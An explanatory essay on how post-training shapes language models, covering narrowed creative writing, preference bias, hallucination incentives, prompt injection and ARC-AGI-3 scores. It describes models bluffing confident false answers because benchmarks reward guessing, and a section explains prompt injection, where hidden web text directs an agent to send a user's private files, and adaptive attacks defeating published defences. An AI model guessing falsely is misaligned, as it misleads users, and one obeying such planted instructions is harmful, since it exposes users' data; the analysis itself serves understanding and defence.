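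Several studies have followed open models through post-training. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how Tulu 3, a model built on Llama, continued poems. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested versions of Olmo 3 on 15 sets of tasks, including story writing. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a larger OLMo model to continue stories from *The New Yorker* and two collections of less professional fiction. All these models went through *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on choices between pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

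| Model | Measure | Base | After imitation | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | Variety of poems | 45.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% | – |
| Olmo 3 7B, conversational version | Share of the base model's variety, 15 tasks | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning version | Share of the base model's variety, 15 tasks | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| OLMo 32B | Variety of style compared with *New Yorker* writers | 6.03 times | 0.84 times | 0.49 times | 0.52 times |

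Imitation training reduced variety the most in every case, DPO usually reduced it further, and RLVR had little effect. Karouzos and colleagues also tested models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. These kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, and nearly all of it in stories. But a language model used for comparison chose these models' stories over the base model's only about half the time. So reinforcement learning on checkable problems seems to change a model's fiction very little.

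Reasoning-focused training can still narrow a model's prose through imitation. Olmo 3's reasoning version learned from 2.3 million worked answers written by only two other models, and it lost 62% of its variety during this training. The conversational version started from the same narrowed model, trained on answers from more sources, and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. Switching off the reasoning version's reasoning restored only about 14% of the variety its stories had lost in training.

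Some loss of variety is welcome. The final Olmo 3 models' stories had lost 63% of their variety, but the judge model chose them over the base model's more than 97% of the time. Li and colleagues' base model varied its style six times as much as *The New Yorker*'s writers did, so reducing that variety at first made it more like them. Post-training then reduced it too far, to about half of theirs.

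Li and colleagues also classified the emotion in each sentence. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together accounted for about 41% of the sentences by *New Yorker* writers, 80% of the base model's and 20% of the final model's. By this measure, post-training brought the model closer to the human writers, from 39 points above their share to 21 points below it. Li and colleagues conclude that post-training moved the model farther from human writers, which is true of style, where the measured distance roughly doubled. The final model also continued professional and amateur stories in almost the same style, although the human writers' styles differed greatly.

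### Why typical answers win

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the narrowing to the people who compare answers, who tend to prefer familiar text. They write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is how good answer y to request x really is, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives that answer, and α is the strength of the preference for familiar text. α was estimated from 6,874 pairs of answers that annotators had rated equally correct. The more probable answer in a pair usually got a higher rating for helpfulness, and the estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

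If several answers are equally good, RLHF then changes their probabilities to

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/τ

and τ is again the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose a base model has three equally good ways to begin a story and uses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If γ is 3, the trained model uses them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time. If γ is 7, it uses the first one 97% of the time. A slight preference for the familiar can therefore almost eliminate the alternatives, even if nobody dislikes them.

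The estimates of α may be too high, because more probable answers may also be clearer or better organised, and correctness ratings don't capture those qualities. Preference bias also can't explain the large losses during imitation training, which doesn't use preferences.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that model judges prefer longer answers, their own writing and text they find easy to predict. It also reports that post-training makes a model's own prose more predictable but hardly changes which writing it prefers as a judge.

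GRPO can magnify such biases because it measures advantages in standard deviations. If a judge gives four equally good stories 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.9, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as if the scores were 9, 7, 7 and 5. The judge's quirks then determine what the model learns, because the stories don't differ in quality.

Judges seem to be less reliable in such cases. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of hundreds of answers to open-ended requests. Reward models and model judges agreed less with people on answers of similar quality and on answers that people disagreed about. Part of this is unavoidable, since any judge that makes random errors will look worse when the real differences are small. But a developer trying to improve a good model's writing has to rely on the judge for these comparisons.

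Sometimes a habit has a simpler cause, such as particular stories in the training data. Language models have often written stories about a man called Elias or about a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that the researchers Hamilton and Mimno traced this habit in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The model's developer presumably didn't intend to teach it this habit.

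### Similar answers from different companies

Jiang and colleagues argue that different companies' models also write alike, and call this an "artificial hivemind". They gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

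These figures are less alarming than they sound. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests (0.1 to 0.2) as a baseline, but answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect is real. Neither team measured how similar people's answers would be.

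Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the best-known example with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, asking each model 50 times for a metaphor about time. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. But time was one of the topics with the least varied answers among the 12 they tried.

A different prompt can bring out much of the missing variety, so the models still have it. Zhang and colleagues asked models to give five answers at once and estimate each answer's probability. This raised the variety of poems from the DPO-trained version of Tulu from 10.8% to about 30%, or two-thirds of the base model's level.

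Asking a model for several responses at once can work nearly as well as also asking it to estimate their probabilities. People rated pairs of jokes on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The pairs scored 1.83 when the model wrote jokes one at a time, 2.93 when it wrote five at once and 3.01 when it also estimated probabilities. For stories, only the request that included probabilities clearly increased variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no advantage in asking for probabilities on questions with many short answers.

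### Models trained on authors' books

Models may write blandly because developers have neglected writing or because they can't do any better. The most direct test is to train a model specifically to write well. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did this with GPT-4o in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*.

The researchers first asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and details of what the passage should contain.

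The researchers then trained 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of one living author. They cut the books into short excerpts and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. Each copy learned to produce its author's excerpts from these descriptions. The researchers excluded from the training data the original excerpts that the test was based on.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages without knowing who or what had written them. The writers never judged their own work. The following shares, calculated from the paper's odds ratios, show how often readers chose the AI's passage.

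| Readers | Question | AI with instructions only | AI trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o on authors' books, without a verifier or reinforcement learning. Training a copy and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81. Results were no better for authors with more published text, which suggests that the books mostly brought out an ability GPT-4o already had. An AI detector flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions alone but 3% of those from the trained copies, partly because the copies used fewer clichés. Other experiments found that imitation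 training makes a model's writing less varied, but here it improved the prose, so the effect evidently depends heavily on what the model imitates.

This is strong evidence that GPT-4o's usual style was not the best it could do, at least in short passages. Its lead in quality over the trained writers is less certain, since the margin of error puts the 58% anywhere from about 52% to 63%. The writers were also paid $75 a passage to imitate somebody else, which may not have produced their best work. The passages were too short to test whether a model can plan a novel.

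A general assistant is also harder to train than a model that imitates one author, because it has to write legal letters and bedtime stories as well as literary fiction. Developers also have a legal reason for caution. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that training a model on copyrighted books to emulate their author should not count as fair use under US law.

### Rewards for writing

Developers can score writing without a verifier by giving a model a rubric, as they do for other professional work. Liu and colleagues tried to teach models to revise as they reason, which they had lacked the habit of doing. One model wrote a draft, another criticised it against a rubric, and the first rewrote it as if it had thought of the criticism itself. The researchers kept only the revisions that raised the score. They trained Qwen3 models to imitate about 3,000 of these examples, then used reinforcement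 learning on 5,000 more requests. A judge rewarded the models for matching or beating a good reference answer and for each useful revision they made while reasoning.

Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 80.7 after it was trained to imitate examples, then to 83.8 after reinforcement learning. That is higher than Claude Sonnet 4's 81.8 and close to GPT-5's 85.9. The reward for useful revisions accounted for 1.6 points of the gain. With reinforcement learning alone, the model reached 78.4. Training aimed at writing added 12 points, while switching on the model's reasoning had added less than one. Yin and colleagues' experiment with chat prompts also produced large gains in open-ended work once the training included such work.

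But language models wrote the rubrics, supplied the rewards and scored the test. Liu and colleagues checked that the rubrics agreed with human judgement, but the judges of psychological depth chose the reasoning model's story 59 times out of 60 despite a similar check. Some of the 12 points may therefore reflect judges' preferences more than readers'.

A reward can also encourage variety. Li and colleagues mention one method that favours rare but high-quality answers in preference training, and another that gives extra weight to answers that differ from the rest.

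### Decline or difference in taste

Readers often disagree about which prose is better, so a model that seems to write worse may only write differently. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, general readers hardly agreed with each other about quality, with agreement of about 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement among the trained writers was 0.41 for the passages written from instructions alone and 0.67 for those from the trained copies. General readers also liked the standard models' prose, which the trained writers mostly rejected. In a New York Times quiz that the paper cites, more than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and AI, and 54% preferred the AI's.

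If ordinary annotators have similar tastes, preference training will produce prose that most people like slightly better and many professional writers dislike. Developers would then have trained models to suit one kind of taste, rather than neglected writing. The writers' agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because they came from similar programmes, where they may have learned the same preferences.

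Agreement among readers depends on how much the texts differ in quality, as well as on taste. The seven students who compared reasoning models' stories scored only 0.07 on a similar scale of agreement. Other readers scored about 0.72 when they applied the same criteria to older stories, which differed much more in quality. People can evidently agree on which stories are bad, even if they disagree about which of two decent ones is better.

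Researchers can also measure the loss of variety without asking anyone which story is better, though how much it matters depends on the reader. A parent who asks for one bedtime story loses nothing if thousands of other families get much the same one, but an editor who receives hundreds of similar stories will notice.

The complaints about GPT-5.2's writing are difficult to dismiss as a matter of taste. Readers differ on how ornate they like prose to be, but few want a chatbot's answers to be hard to read. Altman also didn't defend the writing as a new style.

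## Weaknesses that persisted despite heavy effort, and some that did not

OpenAI has said it neglected GPT-5.2's prose, so that model's poor writing doesn't show that writing is hard for models. A weakness that persists after years of work by developers is better evidence that something besides neglect is holding models back.

It is easy to choose such cases unfairly. Someone who lists only the weaknesses that lasted will conclude that some tasks resist training, and someone who lists only those that disappeared will conclude that effort fixes everything. A fair list of *targeted weaknesses* has to include both, and each case should meet four conditions:

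- A public benchmark measures it, so developers can't have overlooked it.
- It costs developers money, for example because customers won't trust the product.
- Developers have documented their work on it over several years.
- Somebody has measured it recently, because a score from 2025 may describe a problem that no longer exists.

Few real cases fully meet all four conditions. The third is the hardest to check because companies rarely publish what they spend on a problem.

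### Confident false answers

Language models sometimes give a false answer as confidently as a true one, which researchers call *hallucination*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace the problem to both stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns which statements are probable. For spelling there is a pattern to learn, but for birthdays there is none, and a model that has rarely or never seen a particular person's birthday can't distinguish the right date from 364 wrong ones. They prove that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Leaving out some correction terms that are usually small, the result is

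share of false statements a base model produces ≥ 2 × share of statements it misjudges

where the statements to judge are an even mix of true and false ones. If a base model misjudges 10% of them, at least about 20% of what it writes will be false. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), reached a related result for facts without a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

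But this applies to base models that predict text well. A model can avoid every such error by answering "I don't know", and post-training could teach it when to do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often doesn't, because most tests reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at best.

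Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One declines to answer the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets a quarter of them right. Under ordinary scoring, the cautious model gets 60 points and the guesser gets 70. Deducting one point for each wrong answer lowers the guesser's score to 40, and deducting three lowers it to −20.

In general, if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and "I don't know" earns 0, a model that is right with probability c should answer only when

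c − (1 − c) · k > 0, or c > k/(1 + k)

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, answering raises a model's expected score only if the model is more than 75% confident. With no penalty, answering raises the expected score however unsure the model is. (The paper's text gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to state a confidence threshold in their instructions. They think adding more specialised hallucination tests will achieve little while the best-known leaderboards still reward bluffing.

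RLVR can create the same incentive directly, because a verifier that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, one guess is right, four are wrong and three admit ignorance. Under GRPO, the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so training discourages admitting ignorance as much as answering wrongly. If wrong answers score −3 instead, the advantages become +1.44 for the right answer, +0.83 for admitting ignorance and −0.98 for the wrong ones. A developer can therefore use the same verifier to teach caution by changing the scores.

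### Why some models guess far more than others

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark that penalises guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore loses as much as a right answer gains, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

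When the AA-Omniscience benchmark appeared in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Gemini 3 Pro led with a score of 13, mostly because it answered more questions correctly than its rivals (The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). After GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the top score was 44.

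Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on the questions it did not get right. This rate differed greatly among the leading models in October and November 2026.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
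| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Models this similar in general ability guess at different rates, which suggests that guessing isn't a limit of the technology. Google evidently found a way to make its models decline to answer, and nothing suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't do the same. Even a tiny model can do it. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest guessing rate, 1%, in an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis.

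That tiny model also shows why the rate is a poor measure by itself. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero but is useless. Now suppose a model is 60% sure of its answer to each of ten questions. To maximize its expected main score on the benchmark, it should answer all ten, and it can expect to get six right and four wrong. But its hallucination rate on those questions would then be 100%.

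So a rate needs to be read together with accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 led that earlier set of results with 67% of answers right, and its main score was 43. It must therefore have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, which means it guessed at nearly three-quarters of the questions it didn't get right.

The value of caution depends on how a model is used. A model that gets 60% of the questions right and guesses as often as GPT-6.2 Astra would have a main score of about 36. One as cautious as Gemini 4 Argon would get the same score with only 39% right. A pharmacist should prefer the more cautious model, though someone settling a casual argument might prefer the other. Developers who sell one model to both have to compromise, and a company that competes on accuracy will tend to accept more guessing.

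The benchmark's incentives may have influenced Google. If so, Kalai and colleagues were too pessimistic about specialised tests. The low rates don't seem to come from memorised questions, because scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models. But a model could learn to decline short factual questions and still invent a detail in the middle of a long report, which Artificial Analysis doesn't test here.

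Developers' own figures are hard to compare with these, because a rate measured on questions that a model mostly gets right will be much lower than one that counts only its failures. OpenAI also revised its figure for GPT-6 Astra, giving a hallucination rate of 4.2% at launch, then 2%, then 4.2% again, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was one of several results the company changed after publication.

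False answers meet all four conditions, and they have persisted in some of the best models. But other leading models rarely give them on the same test, so the difficulty of the problem can't be the main cause.

### Instructions hidden in web pages and documents

An AI agent that reads email or browses the web will come across text written by strangers, and some of it may contain instructions meant for the agent, such as to send a private file to someone the user doesn't know. This is usually called *prompt injection*. It is hard to prevent because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and has to infer which parts to obey.

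A company can't give an agent access to its accounts if a stranger's web page can take control of it, which limits the agent's commercial use. Developers have published defences and tests for several years. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser succeeded about 1% of the time, even when the attacker adapted to the model. The company still called that a meaningful risk and said no browser agent is immune. A month later OpenAI compared the problem to scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

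These figures are a year old, and AI models change a lot in a year, so the figures are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed today. Of the weaknesses that persisted, hidden instructions fit the fourth condition least well.

There is still reason to expect trouble, because attackers adapt to defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined 12 published defences against hidden instructions and similar attacks, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Resisting a fixed list of attacks in a test therefore doesn't show that a model will resist attacks outside that list.

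Repetition also favours the attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts will include at least one success 63% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one version of an attack will probably resist similar ones, so the true figure should be lower. A developer can also block an attacker who keeps trying. Still, a 99% success rate can be unacceptable for resisting attacks, even though it would be excellent on a mathematics benchmark.

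Prompt injection fits poorly with the idea that checkable tasks improve fastest. In a simulated office, a script can easily check whether an agent sent a file that an attacker's instructions asked for, so a developer can run reinforcement learning on as many attacks as it can generate. But the developer can't generate the attacks that people will devise next year after studying the trained model. Training an agent to ignore all instructions from strangers would also make it less useful, because a user may ask it to follow the assembly instructions on a manufacturer's website.

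### Operating software and understanding scenes

Computer use meets the conditions well. The OSWorld benchmark has measured it publicly since 2024, companies sell agents that do it, and sellers of training environments have built copies of common programs for developers to train models on. Models have largely overcome the weakness on the original, shorter tasks, but it persists on the longer ones in OSWorld 2.0, of which Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6%.

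Agents often failed the longer tasks because they lost track of their instructions, a problem developers have been working on. OpenAI says earlier models sometimes treated a user's message during a task as a new goal and dropped the original request, and that GPT-6 Astra incorporates such messages and continues the task. If so, the 20.6% figure from June 2026 probably understates what the newest models can do.

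Everyday scenes are a less certain case. The best model answers only about 55% of the questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* correctly. Researchers have tested models on questions about pictures for many years, but this benchmark only appeared in 2026, so developers have had little time to work on what it measures. It is also hard to say how much the weakness matters commercially. A robot maker would care whether a model can judge if a vehicle fits into a gap, but most chatbot customers would not.

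The recent history of another benchmark makes it unlikely that the low score is due to poor spatial reasoning in general.

### How ARC-AGI-3 fell

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 to test whether a system can work out rules it has never seen. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games in which nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

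Language models' scores on the first version of ARC-AGI rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power, as Chollet wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2024). On ARC-AGI-2, the best commercial model had reached 37.6% by December 2025, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. A weakness that barely changes for years can evidently disappear in months, which is a good reason to be cautious about any weakness that seems to have lasted.

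ARC-AGI-3 went faster still.

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the later ones come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Faisal (2026) stresses in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score required a special set-up. On the standard set-up, Mowshowitz reports an even higher score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

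The scale makes low scores look worse than they are. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for each level roughly as

level score = (actions a typical successful person needed / actions the model needed)²

so a model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Even so, the early models really were failing. A model that finished only the introductory level of every five-level game, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7%, and in March no model reached even 1%.

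By September, however, GPT-6 Astra with the adapted set-up used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize. Once a model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected models that solved the games to need many more actions.

ARC Prize's phrase "100% solvable by humans" means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, not that an average person scores 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

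### How much of the rise came from the set-up

Differences in memory explain most of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. Under the standard set-up, a model loses its private reasoning after every action and keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. When the record of a game grows too long, the set-up deletes the oldest part. OpenAI compared this with its own products, which keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it. Turning on those two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it generated to about a sixth of the earlier amount.

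ARC Prize replied that it uses one set-up for every company so that scores are comparable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It has since begun publishing both kinds of score. The standard set-up is better for comparing companies, but the adapted one seems fairer for judging whether a model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, since people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted set-up, even at a reasoning setting of "none".

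Better memory explains only part of the rise, because the models themselves also improved greatly between May and November. With the standard set-up, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. Even with the better memory, GPT-5.6 Sol solved well under half of what it could have.

### What developers did about ARC-AGI-3

Developers had strong reasons to work on these games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reported that four leading companies had included ARC-AGI scores when releasing models. The 2026 contest offered $2 million in prizes, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Chollet had expected a leading model to master the benchmark in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it, but it took about half that time.

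The games are also ideal for reinforcement learning because a program can restart one at any time, run it at 1,000 frames per second and report whether the player has completed a level. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer could exploit this kind of task without seeing the private test. The developer would have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the reasoning that worked, repeating the cycle for potentially millions of puzzles.

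The Foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions, perhaps unintentionally. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although neither the code nor the benchmark appeared in the prompt. OpenAI had openly trained o3 on part of the first version's public puzzles.

To make this harder, the Foundation built the 110 private games of ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the 25 public ones. An early experiment suggests that this precaution matters. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 software they had designed around a few public games, and its score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they trained their 2026 models on home-made games of this kind. OpenAI has disclosed only its work on the set-up.

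Entrants in the public contest were more open about their methods. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used an open Qwen model and reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with a single graphics card and nine hours of computing. The system tested guesses about each game's rules in short bursts of actions and saved what it had confirmed to files for later use. It was not trained on the test games, though some versions used a model that had been trained beforehand with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open model, scored between 3% and 6% on ARC Prize's list that autumn, but on a different set of games. Frieder credits the system's result to many small design choices rather than a single breakthrough.

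The contest's winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Its earlier entry, which won a prize in June, had a small open model write and run Python code to play, which ARC Prize described as "treating each game like an interactive coding problem". GPT-6 Astra did much the same when it had access to a programming tool. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. Programming skill that developers had trained for commercial use also helped with puzzles that have no commercial demand.

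In March the Foundation argued that reasoning models succeed only where they have enough knowledge of the subject and exact feedback, and that they remain tied to the tasks they trained on. If so, high scores on unfamiliar private games must mean that developers trained their models on very similar ones. Some evidence suggests instead that the models improved more generally. Before the big rise in scores, GPT-5.6 Sol had already beaten a randomly generated challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. By November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had a model that scored above 95%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%, while its small Claude Haiku 5.5, released a month earlier, scored 2.8%. If practice on similar games were enough, the small model would probably have scored higher, although Anthropic may not have given it that practice,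 or ARC Prize may have tested the two models under different set-ups.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't meet the condition about commercial cost, and developers had months to work on it, not years, so models' success on it can't show that every targeted weakness will be overcome. But it does rule out a general inability to reason about space as the explanation for poor results on everyday scenes. The games are full of shapes, directions and obstacles, and models now handle them better than most people. The models receive each frame as text, with a symbol for every cell of the grid, whereas in photographs and video they have to get that information from the image themselves. Much of the remaining weakness probably lies in that step.

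### Why the remaining weaknesses last

The lack of a good verifier explains fewer of these cases than one might expect. It is the most natural explanation for bland prose, but OpenAI neglected prose, so that case doesn't clearly meet the condition about effort. The cases that clearly meet it all involve work that can be checked. An answer key can identify a false answer, and a script can detect a misdirected email or an unfinished expense claim. Checkable cases dominate partly because the test for inclusion requires a public benchmark, and most benchmarks cover checkable work. Many lasting weaknesses in uncheckable work may be missing because nobody measures them well enough.

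Models still give false answers mainly because developers have conflicting goals. They want a model that answers as many questions as possible but never makes up an answer, and most leaderboards reward only the first. This explanation implies that hallucination rates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models should fall quickly, without any new technique, if the main benchmarks began to deduct points for errors. If the rates stayed around 50%, these models would have to be worse than Google's at recognising gaps in their knowledge.

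Hidden instructions are different because attackers adapt. More training can keep lowering the success rate of known attacks, but attackers can look for new ones, much as banks still lose money to fraud after decades of work. Developers can make more progress by limiting the damage, for instance by having an agent ask the user before it sends a file or spends money. That makes the product safer, but it doesn't make the model better at telling instructions from information.

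Long computer tasks are the best candidate for a weakness caused by the difficulty of the task itself. They have verifiers, customers and funding, and nobody is working against the agent. But each attempt takes hundreds of steps, so the same training budget allows far fewer attempts than in mathematics, and the agent has to remember what matters throughout. Memory was also the main obstacle in ARC-AGI-3's standard set-up, and changing two settings removed much of that obstacle. If similar changes raise scores on OSWorld 2.0 as sharply, the weakness was mostly in the software around the model.

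It is too early to tell whether models do poorly on everyday scenes because the task is hard or because developers have neglected it. Guo and colleagues had to discard most of the questions they drafted, so such training material is expensive, and developers may not have bought much of it yet. A developer could find out by training a model on, say, 100,000 new questions about photographs and video. If the score then stayed near 55%, the problem would be in how these models process images.
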